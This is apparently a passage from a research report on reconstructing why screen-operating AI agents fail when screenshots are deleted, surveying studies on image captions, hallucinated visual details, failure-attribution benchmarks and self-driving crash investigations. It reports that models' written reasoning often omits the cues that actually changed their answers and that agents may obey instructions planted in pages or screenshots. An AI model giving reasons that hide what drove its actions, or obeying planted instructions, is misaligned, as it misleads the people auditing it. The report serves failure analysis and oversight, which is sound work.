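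Once the harness has pruned a screenshot, later steps depend on what the agent wrote about it, much as the language model in a chained voice agent depends on the transcript. An investigator asking why step 30 went wrong may need the agent's note from step 6 more than the screenshot it describes.

The text can also narrow down the cause. Suppose the expenses agent wrote before its click, "The claim for 1,400 is at the top. I will approve it." It apparently meant to click the upper button it clicked, so a missing coordinate conversion is unlikely to have caused the error. If it had written "at the bottom", the mismatch between its words and its click would have made that fault one of the most likely causes.

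But the sentence fits the other four explanations. It is false if the model misread a digit or guessed one that the reminder had hidden, and true if the application re-sorted the list after the capture. An agent following a planted instruction could also have written it. The investigator needs the image to tell whether the sentence is true.

The main objection to relying on such text is that the description and the click come from the same model and the same image. If the model misread the 7 as a 1, it would write "1,400" and click the matching button, and the two entries would agree because both came from the same misreading.

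In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the perception errors in failed steps by screen-operating agents into four kinds. An agent may misjudge the state of the whole screen, report an element that isn't there, get an element's properties wrong, or misunderstand how elements relate to each other. Its description can be fluent in all four cases. They call an action a hallucination only if the agent could have chosen better from the information it had, which nobody can judge without the screenshot. An agent that saw two amounts with their first digits covered could have closed the reminder or asked the manager, so the payment of 7,400 would probably qualify.

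### What a correct description leaves out

*Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on agents' visual memory, measured how much information is lost when captions replace images. It started with 245 stored memories that contained enough information to answer a question. With captions in place of the images, only 60.8% of them were still sufficient when GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, and 67.3% when Qwen3-VL-4B did. In one screen example, the captions left out a small loading spinner or called it a gear icon. That spinner could be all an investigator needs, because it shows that the page was still loading.

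Both caption writers are small models, and a stronger one would probably omit less. But skill at answering questions about images doesn't guarantee useful captions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model answer 33,027 questions, about 50 per image, from captions alone. It found that among models with nearly identical scores on ordinary image questions, caption usefulness dropped by up to 32%.

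An agent also writes its notes before anyone knows what will go wrong. *MemEye* (2026), another test of visual memory, compares generic captions with captions written for the task. An investigator would need a caption that includes the details relevant to a failure that hasn't happened yet. The expenses agent had no reason to note the order of the claims or the position of the reminder unless it already suspected a problem.

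### Descriptions of images that never arrived

A detailed description doesn't prove that the model received an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in such tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The models invented number plates and medical diagnoses, among other details, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images.

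Newer models may behave better, and these questions were worded as if an image were present. But the prompts in an agent's harness are often worded the same way, with an instruction to act on the current screen. If an upload fails, the log may contain a plausible account of a screen that the model never received.

Even when the image did arrive, the model may have answered from the question alone. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), nobody can observe this directly from the output, so the study compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that eliminated invented answers about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. For a computer agent, the equivalent would be a screenshot of the right application at the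 wrong moment, such as the claims page from an earlier step.

### Did the agent use the image?

Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, examined agents that receive an image and a question and then search the web for the answer. They ran four models on 200 tasks each and recorded every step. A language model then judged each run, with the image and the correct answer available to it. A silent failure is a defect in the run that the final answer doesn't reveal. Three of the six types in their taxonomy matter most here:

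| Silent failure | What the agent does | What a reviewer needs to detect it | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | Answers from the question or prior knowledge without making enough use of the image | The image, and preferably a second run without it | 25% (kappa 0.03) |
| Cross-modal contradiction | Follows retrieved text that conflicts with the image | The image | 79% (kappa 0.47) |
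| Provenance hallucination | Cites a web address, date or source that no tool returned | The tools' output | 96% (kappa 0.32) |

The other types are citing a source that doesn't support the claim, reaching a right answer through wrong evidence, and running searches that contribute nothing to the answer.

The last column compares the main judge with a model from a different family on 100 runs. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The judges disagreed about modality shortcuts on 75 of the 100 runs, which implies that one applied the label far more often than the other. They disagreed about whether the agent had made enough use of the image even though they had the image and the full log. The 96% agreement on provenance hallucination is weak evidence that the judges can identify it, because they rarely found any and so mostly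 agreed that it was absent.

Wu and colleagues counted a run as truly correct only if its answer was right and the judge had flagged none of the six failures. Among runs that produced an answer, this lowered accuracy by between 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o (from 22.9% to 22.3%) and 7.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 61.3% to 54.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of contradictions but the highest rate of modality shortcuts, often because it identified the image without searching for it. When they gave GPT-4o a reverse image search, its rate of modality shortcuts fell by 23.2 points and its rate of contradictions rose by 13.5. Because the judges agreed so little, the figures for shortcuts depend heavily on the choice of judge.

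Wu and colleagues got a clearer result from a second experiment, in which they reran 208 correct runs with a blank white image in place of the original. Only two still produced the right answer, and in both, the question contained enough information to answer it. Some answers would have changed even with the original image, but hardly 206 of them. The experiment shows that the agents needed the image, but not which part of it they relied on.

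*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar failure in teams of models that play medical specialists and discuss a case. A language model audited 14,400 cases from three text-only datasets and three with medical images. It recorded "modality neglect" when an agent answered without using the input that the question required. It recorded this in 4.59% of all cases and in 16.26% of those from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, counting each case once however many of its steps had the fault. In one example, the question was about a structure marked on an image, and the agent replied with a general statement about amyloid fibrils.

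The overall rate includes text-only cases, so it understates the problem for images, but the auditor probably also raised some false alarms. Medical experts reviewed 20 cases that it had flagged for modality neglect and 20 that it had not. The published accuracy score (an F1 of 0.919) corresponds to 17 of the 20 flags being confirmed and no missed cases among the other 20. If the same proportions held across all cases, the overall rate would be about 3.9%, but 20 unflagged cases are too few to rule out a fair number of misses.

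This kind of check catches generic replies, but an agent that invents specific visual details may pass it. Zhu and colleagues counted unsupported factual or visual observations separately and found them in 16.63% of cases. In one PathVQA case, an agent mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp but still chose the right answer. The other agents built on its description and unanimously chose a wrong answer. Someone reading only the transcript would see several specialists agree and have no sign that the clamp didn't exist.

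### Does the stated reasoning name what changed the answer?

An agent that used the image may still give reasons that differ from what influenced it. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, tested this by removing a single object from a photograph. For the statement "Children running near ducks", for example, they had an image editor remove the ducks. They asked a model whether the statement fitted each picture and compared its answers and explanations. If the answer changed, the ducks had probably mattered, and a faithful explanation should have mentioned them.

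Menzat and colleagues ran eight open models on 5,307 pairs of pictures and used a separate model to check whether either explanation named the missing object. When the answer changed, the step-by-step reasoning written before it named the object in only 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Explanations written after the answer named it somewhat more often, in 45% to 59% of cases. The explanations also sometimes mentioned an object whose removal had made little difference.

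These figures probably understate the models' faithfulness. As a control, Menzat and colleagues had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When it reasoned first, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, still changed its answer in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when an object was missing. More than half of its changed answers in the object-removal test may therefore have had nothing to do with the object. Its reasoning named the object in 47% of changed answers and in 37% of all pairs. If the rate was 37% for changes unrelated to the object, it would be about 60% for changes the missing object caused. The reasoning would still have left out the object in about 40% of the changes it caused.

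Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, took 50 pictures of coloured shapes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had judged correctly, and added marks that suggested a wrong answer. The model then chose the wrong answer for 44 pictures, and for 40 of those it didn't mention the marks. With a misleading written hint as well, it was wrong on 49. It mentioned the written hint in 40 of those 49 explanations, but the marks in only eight. So if the agent in the expenses case had obeyed a planted instruction, it might be more likely to mention the instruction in its notes if it was text in the prompt than if it was a mark inside the screenshot.

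A company might respond by telling its agent to list the evidence for each action. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried a similar instruction on 40 pictures. The explanations became more informative, as the number of errors in which the model did not mention the hints fell from six to zero, but the total number of errors stayed at 39.

Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, followed the marks without mentioning them in only two of 48 pictures. In small trials with newer commercial models, a GPT-6 model followed misleading hints in 19 of 22 cases on one test and never mentioned them, while a Gemini model followed them in 20 of 42 cases on another and mentioned them every time. An investigator can't assume that because one model reports the hints it followed, another will too.

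Most of this evidence comes from photographs and simple shapes, and agents working on screens may differ. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) cites earlier work in which the actions of phone-operating agents did not match their words. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), Liu, Pan and colleagues altered the visual and textual steps in models' reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They concluded that the visual part was not faithful.

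### When a second description helps

The agent's text shows what the agent reported and what information later steps had. If a company doesn't keep the image, it needs a description from another source, made while the image still exists, to establish what was on the screen.

A second vision-language model can check the first model's account if it receives the image but not that account. Otherwise it may repeat what the first model said, as agents in the medical study repeated earlier views at some point in 98.42% of cases. It should also be a different model, because a copy of the first is likely to misread the same digit. It helps to ask the second model specific questions, such as whether anything covers part of the text. But it can also miss a spinner or guess a hidden digit, so agreement between the two models is only moderate evidence.

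A screen parser is less likely than the agent to guess. Some parsers read the text in the screenshot with character recognition, and others take it from the page's code or from the accessibility data that software provides for screen readers. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) refuse to accept the agent's own text as evidence for an action and rely on such parsers instead. These sources can be incomplete, however. The claims page's code contains both amounts in full but would not show a reminder from another program. An attacker who controls the page may also be able to falsify both its code and its appearance.

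The investigator of the 7,400 would learn the most from the difference between two parsers' outputs. The parser reading the page's code would return the amounts 7,400 and 1,400, while the one running character recognition on the screenshot would return only ",400" twice. If the times of both readings were also recorded, this difference would suggest that something had covered the first digits, even if the company had since deleted the screenshot.

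## How well can a failure be diagnosed from an incomplete record?

After a failure, an investigator often has only fragments of the record, such as a click, a sentence the agent wrote and perhaps the output of a screen parser. Researchers have begun to measure how much worse a diagnosis gets when parts of the record are missing. Most of their tests use text, and most address a narrower question than the one facing the investigator of the 7,400.

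### What the scores measure

In a failure attribution benchmark, a judge, usually a language model, reads the record of a failed run and identifies which component caused the failure and at which step. In some benchmarks, the judge also identifies the type of error. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names exactly the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled component.

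Which step is blamed for a failure depends on the definition. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent misreads an amount at step 6, and a second agent, whose job is to check amounts, lets it through at step 8. The blamed step is step 6 under the first definition but step 8 under the second, because the checker could still have saved the run.

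People disagree even when they share a definition. Chen and colleagues' three annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step before they discussed difficult cases.

Finding the faulty step is only part of a diagnosis. In the expenses case, a judge could use the two-line log to identify the click on the upper button as the faulty step. The judge would get a perfect score for finding the step, but all five explanations would still be possible.

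### Progress on text

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark Who&When in 2025, with 184 failed runs by teams of agents. They tested three ways of using a language model to find the step responsible for a failure: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log until one step remained. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of these methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

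Deng and colleagues now report up to 52.7% on the same runs. The best of the three original methods reaches 31.5% to 37.5% with the newer models they used, so the models account for part of the gain. The rest comes from their method, DeFA, which traces how information passed from step to step.

DeFA uses a language model to link the steps of a run. Some links follow from the agent system's conventions, such as the link between a tool request and its result, and others connect a step to earlier content that it used. DeFA then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what it affected, and assesses whether a correct alternative at each step would have made the run succeed. When Deng and colleagues hid the traced effects from the final judgment but left every step in place, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

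In one DeFA example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reported five films in common when the correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, so DeFA attributed the error to the comparison. If the trace had held only the comparison and the count, an incomplete table would have explained the error equally well. When an agent works from a screen, the screenshot has the same role as that table.

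Long runs are still difficult, and DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Some of the benchmark's labels are also questionable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 45% of the failures from Who&When's hand-built agent team ended in a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. The harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written, so a label that names a responsible agent cannot represent such a failure.

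### Planted errors are easier to find

Who&When Pro, which Jiale Liu and colleagues published in 2026, contains about 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Each run contains an error planted at a known step, which makes its label reliable, but planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program on labelled failures. It compares the words and letter sequences in a run's entries and ranks the entries by how likely each is to contain the error. It found the exact step in 90.86% of the benchmark's 6,257 text runs, or 88.5% if each agent system counts equally. Its results on natural failures were much lower:

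| Test set | Errors | Average entries per run | Random choice | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Planted | 6 | 31.1% | 88.5% |
| CatchBench, 126 Who&When runs | Natural | 9 | 11.9% | 37.5% |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | 27 | 8.7% | 27.1% |

Longer runs explain some of the drop, because they contain more steps that could be picked by mistake. The planted errors were probably also easier to find because of their wording. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, their program still found 86.75% of the planted errors, so it hardly relied on what a run was about.

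*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identified one such cue in runs by ALFAgent, a text-game agent. Planting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step, so always choosing the last step with reasoning would be right 99.7% of the time. Judges trained on the benchmark had learned this shortcut, and their accuracy fell by up to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the faulty step.

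The results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for a company with its own agent, but they come from a program trained on failures from the same benchmark. On TraceElephant, Qwen2.5-14B, a language model without that training, scored 23.9%, only seven fewer correctly diagnosed runs than RecordRoute. A ranking based on the structural features in Zhao's *GRADE* did no better than a random choice. In a separate test, RecordRoute found 49.0% overall of the planted errors from agent systems it had not seen in training, about the same as always choosing the last step.

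A program like RecordRoute can still save an investigator time. On CatchBench, the faulty step was among its first three choices in 77.8% of runs. An investigator reviewing a long run could start with the screenshots for those three steps, if the company had kept them.

### What the missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of complete and partial records. To build TraceElephant, they placed software between three agent systems and their language models, and recorded every request and reply. They collected 220 failed runs and then hid parts of the record from the judge. These are the results for a judge that could look up individual steps:

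| What the judge received | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No general information about the task, agents and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the individual steps | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points over outputs alone, a relative gain of 76%. Agent accuracy fell less when information was missing, probably because a judge can often guess the responsible component from its role. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs.

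An output-only log records the order in which agents acted but not what each one received. A judge therefore cannot tell an agent that reasoned badly from one that received incomplete information.

Even with the full record, the judge chose the wrong step in about 70% of runs. It also had help that an investigator may lack, such as the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26.1%. The judge was GPT-4o, and a newer model might use the inputs better. Chen and colleagues removed all the step inputs together, so their figures do not show how much a screenshot alone contributes.

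In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, the judge found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third. An early error may become visible only much later. This is a problem for agents that work from a screen, because routine pruning often removes the earliest screenshots first.

Shah and Kathrotia cite similar evidence from coding agents. Judges looked for the origin of security flaws in code that had passed its functional tests, and they agreed least when the trace contained only the final version of the file.

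An incomplete record may still contain useful evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. Such evidence can prove that an error occurred without explaining why, as the manager's instruction does in the expenses case.

### Results for images and video

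*CockpitHAT* (2026), a paper on failures in vehicle systems, points out that the traces in Who&When contain only text. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 70 runs with images and 30 with video from Who&When Pro. They kept each image or video frame next to the text of its step. DeFA found the exact step in 80% of runs with one model and 78% with another, compared with 73% and 72% for the best rival method.

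These results show that a judge can use visual evidence to find a faulty step. But every method received the images, even the one that showed a model the whole run at once, which found the step in 68% of cases. Deng and colleagues did not judge the same runs again without the images, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy would fall if a company had deleted its screenshots.

The runs may also have been fairly easy to diagnose. All had planted errors, and only 17 of the 100 involved several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs from this benchmark out of its test because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. The cues reported in *Auditing Failure Attribution* are a reason to treat the image results with caution, but they don't prove that those results are inflated, because the paper did not find the cues in every agent system.

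DeFA was much less successful at naming the type of error, with 50% and 49% accuracy for the two models, even with the images available. This result is more relevant to the investigator of the 7,400, who already knows the step but is unsure of the type of error.

### A test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia report the largest difference between kinds of record. They propose transfer records, which log what passes between an agent's context, history, memory and surroundings. They ran 120 normal tasks and 120 with planted faults, and compared how often each kind of record led back to the exact step where the fault began. The run counts below are calculated from their percentages.

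| Record | Faulty runs traced to the right step | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 13 of 120 | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 118 of 120 | 98.3% |
| Transfer records without lineage | 58 of 120 | 48.3% |
| Transfer records without approval and server-state links | 78 of 120 | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without comparisons of rewritten text | 100 of 120 | 83.3% |

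Poor records also led to false alarms. With the OpenTelemetry-style spans, the checks reported a violation in 35% of the normal runs, partly because the spans did not show that someone had approved a privileged action.

The faults came in six families of 20 runs each:

- instructions planted in what the agent observed, with a false source
- user constraints lost when the harness summarized the context
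- memories that kept a claim but lost the limits on its use
- an old approval used again after a rollback, which returns the agent to an earlier state
- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
- a helper agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

The losses in the table match these families closely. Without lineage, 60 runs could no longer be traced, equal to three families. Without the approval and server-state links, 40 were lost, equal to two families, and without the comparisons, 18 were lost, almost all of the remaining family. Each family therefore seems to be untraceable without one particular kind of field.

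One would expect that pattern when the same researchers design the faults and the fields meant to reveal them. The experiment is good evidence that the fields work as intended, but weak evidence that a company would trace 98% of its own failures, because real faults may not fit any of the six families.

It also does not measure the value of a stored screenshot, since Shah and Kathrotia describe none of the families as visual. A planted instruction could arrive in a screenshot, but they do not say that any did. In the expenses case, a lineage record could link the click to the hash of a particular screenshot, but that would not explain the click if the company had deleted the image.

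### Recovering who wrote what

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more extreme case, in which the logs and the agents' names are both gone. Its method, implicit execution tracing, hides a signal in the text. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. The method assigns each agent a secret key that slightly shifts these probabilities. An auditor with all the keys later scores successive short windows of the text against every key and looks for points where the best match changes.

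In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text assigned less than a third correctly.

The method recovers part of the evidence needed to attribute failures. Judges identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of runs when given the intact Who&When transcripts, but in at most 4.2% when the agents' names were removed. After the method restored the names as well as it could, judges identified the responsible agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of runs.

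The method only works if the agents used their keys when they wrote the text, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It also cannot restore an image, because the signal depends only on the agent's key and the tokens. Suppose the expenses agent writes "I will approve the claim for 1,400" once after seeing a clear screen and once after seeing a covered one. Both sentences contain the same signal, so an auditor could confirm that the agent wrote them but not which screen it saw before each.

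*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) points out that only software active during the run can both observe an action and create a protected record of it.

### What a rerun needs

Developers often test an explanation for a failure in ordinary software by running the program again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) claims in its title that agents need such a test too. The investigator changes the suspected cause, runs the agent again and checks whether the outcome changes.

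Chen and colleagues tried this with the full inputs and a working copy of each agent system. They chose at most three suspicious steps, reran the task up to each one, and changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake. They then checked only the next three steps, because random variation and noise from tools make longer stretches harder to interpret. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220.

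Most investigators would have less evidence, because without the screenshot they have to rerun the agent on the page as it is now. In the expenses case, the claim for 7,400 is no longer awaiting approval because the company has paid it. An agent that reopens the page finds only the claim for 1,400 and cannot repeat the mistake. The company could restore both claims in a test copy, but the copy would still lack the reminder.

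The model may have changed as well. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the investigator has to test a different model, which may read small digits better or receive a larger copy of the screenshot.

Even when nothing else has changed, a model can give different replies to the same input because it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, makes replies more consistent but does not show which reply the model gave the first time.

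Occasionally, even the complete request is not enough to diagnose a failure. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which the server kept data from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, the kept data changed a protected decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps such data between turns.

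### Why one successful rerun settles little

Suppose the company restores both claims in a test copy and runs the agent again with the same model and harness. This time the agent approves the right claim. Before the rerun, the investigator had given each of the five explanations a 20% chance.

How much the result should change that view depends on how often the agent would get the rerun right under each explanation. The figures here are invented. If the model misread a clear digit, it would get nine reruns out of ten right. If it followed a planted instruction, it would get half of them right, because the instruction is still in the claim's description. If a coordinate conversion was missing, it would get none right, because it would make the same wrong click every time. If the cause was the reminder or a re-sorted list, which are absent from the test, it would get 99 out of 100 right.

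To update the probability of each explanation, the investigator multiplies its initial 20% by the chance of a correct rerun if that explanation is true, then divides by the sum of all five products. For the misread digit, this gives (0.20 × 0.90) / 0.676, or 26.6%.

| Explanation | Chance of a correct rerun | Probability after one | Probability after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | 90% | 26.6% | 6.9% |
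| Obscured screen | 99% | 29.3% | 46.5% |
| Planted instruction | 50% | 14.8% | Almost 0% |
| Stale screenshot | 99% | 29.3% | 46.5% |
| Wrong click position | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One correct rerun rules out a permanent fault in the harness, but it barely changes the probability that the model misread a digit, because a model that misreads one screen in ten will usually succeed on the next attempt. Twenty correct reruns make a misread digit unlikely too.

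More reruns would not distinguish between the last two candidates, the reminder and the re-sorting, because neither occurs in any test. The investigator could stage each one, but if the agent failed both times, that would show only that either could have caused the payment. The original screenshot would show whether a reminder had covered the amounts.

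## What do self-driving crash investigations show about kept and lost sensor data?

Fatal crashes often lead to public investigations or trials, so road vehicles are one of the few fields where outsiders have examined, in detail and on the record, how machines acted on camera and other sensor data. Two American cases show the difference the data can make. After a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the developer gave federal investigators a detailed record of what its software had detected. After a Florida crash in 2019, the manufacturer told the victims' lawyers that it had never received the equivalent record, although the file was on its servers.

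### How far the comparison holds

Driving software repeatedly observes and acts, as an agent that operates a screen does, although neither car ran a language model. Nobody can measure afterward where a pedestrian was at a given moment, just as nobody can capture a pop-up after it has closed. A log of speed, steering and braking does as little to explain a car's actions as a log of clicks does to explain an agent's.

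The comparison also fails because the Arizona car had a separate perception stage, which turned sensor data into a list of objects with labels, positions and predicted paths. The developer could log that list. A model that turns a screenshot directly into a click produces no such list, so an investigator has only the image and whatever the model wrote about it. Newer driving systems that use a single neural network to go from camera images to steering can also lack such a list.

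Crashes are also hard to miss. A car can save its last few seconds of data when an airbag fires, but no comparable event signals that an agent has paid 7,400 instead of 1,400. Investigators can inspect the damaged car and revisit the site after a crash, whereas an agent's virtual desktop may no longer exist once the session ends.

### Tempe, 2018: a record of what the software detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

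The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
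| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The predictions kept changing because each time the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict a path. It relied instead on the typical goal for the new label, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Her successive positions across the road would have shown where she was going, but the software kept discarding them.

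The recorded speeds show how much these errors mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, about 48 metres from the point of collision. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 28 metres. When the software first detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had only about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop. These estimates leave out the time the brakes needed to reach full force, so the real margins were smaller.

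Uber had also programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the operator got no warning. When the delay ended, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

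### Which findings needed the perception data

Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own recording modules, which saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, mostly on how the car moved. With only this data, investigators would have known that the car approached at about 45 mph and barely slowed, but not whether the sensors had failed or the software had either missed the woman or detected her and predicted the wrong path.

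The perception log recorded no sensor failure. It showed that the system detected the pedestrian early but then repeatedly misjudged what she was and where she was going. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from these limitations, and that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Investigators could have learned about that restriction from Uber's engineers, but they needed the log to determine when it took effect in this crash.

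Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the recordings from the dashcam and the car's forward driving camera only about two seconds before impact. Someone who had only those recordings might wrongly conclude that neither a person nor a machine could have noticed her much earlier. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than it appeared in the dashcam video. In a police test there, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away.

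The NTSB's main conclusion relied on video from a camera facing the operator. She said she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the driving system's information. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and the video showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds. A streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as one of the contributing factors. Without the video, investigators would have had much weaker grounds to reject her account.

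The recorded positions also let the companies simulate how other systems would have handled the crash. Uber tested its software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement, the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But without the recorded positions, neither company could have matched its simulation so closely to the actual crash.

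The investigation depended heavily on Uber's cooperation, because Uber supplied the data and played back the sensor information for investigators. The NTSB compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's modules, and the two agreed, but it could not use the Volvo data to confirm how Uber's software had labelled the woman.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a file nobody could find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver's attention. Claims Journal (2026) reports that McGee drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

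After a crash, a Tesla normally packs data from its systems into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an augmented video, meant to show what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a dispute over a snapshot.

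The victims' lawyers began asking for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla said its search had found diagnostic logs and video from the forward-facing camera, but no snapshot. The lawyers could therefore see the road ahead of the car, but not how the car's software had interpreted it. A company is in a similar position if it has saved an agent's screenshots but not a list of which ones the model received.

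Tesla explained that its servers normally list a snapshot under the number of the car's Autopilot computer and store the unpacked files under a trip number. It said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. But the data was on its servers. Tesla's search could not distinguish a file that had never arrived from one that the index did not lead to.

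The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. After a joint inspection that October, Tesla produced more log data but still not the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot from the Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes, received confirmation and "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file removes the name the system uses to find it, but the contents can remain on the chip until something overwrites them. According to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, which quotes the Washington Post, a hacker known as greentheonly found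 the key data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents.

Electrek also reports that Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, recovered the file's name, its SHA-1 hash and its path on Tesla's server. With the hash, the plaintiffs could check whether a file on the server was the one the car had sent.

### What the judge and the jury decided

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data. They claimed that someone at the company had tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to request it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the judge either to decide the case in their favour or to treat the alleged defect in Autopilot as proven.

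On 14 April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate and produce the evidence, but that the plaintiffs had not shown that Tesla had wilfully withheld the evidence or tried to destroy it. She also saw no significant harm to the plaintiffs' case, because they had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert costs reasonably related to producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video.

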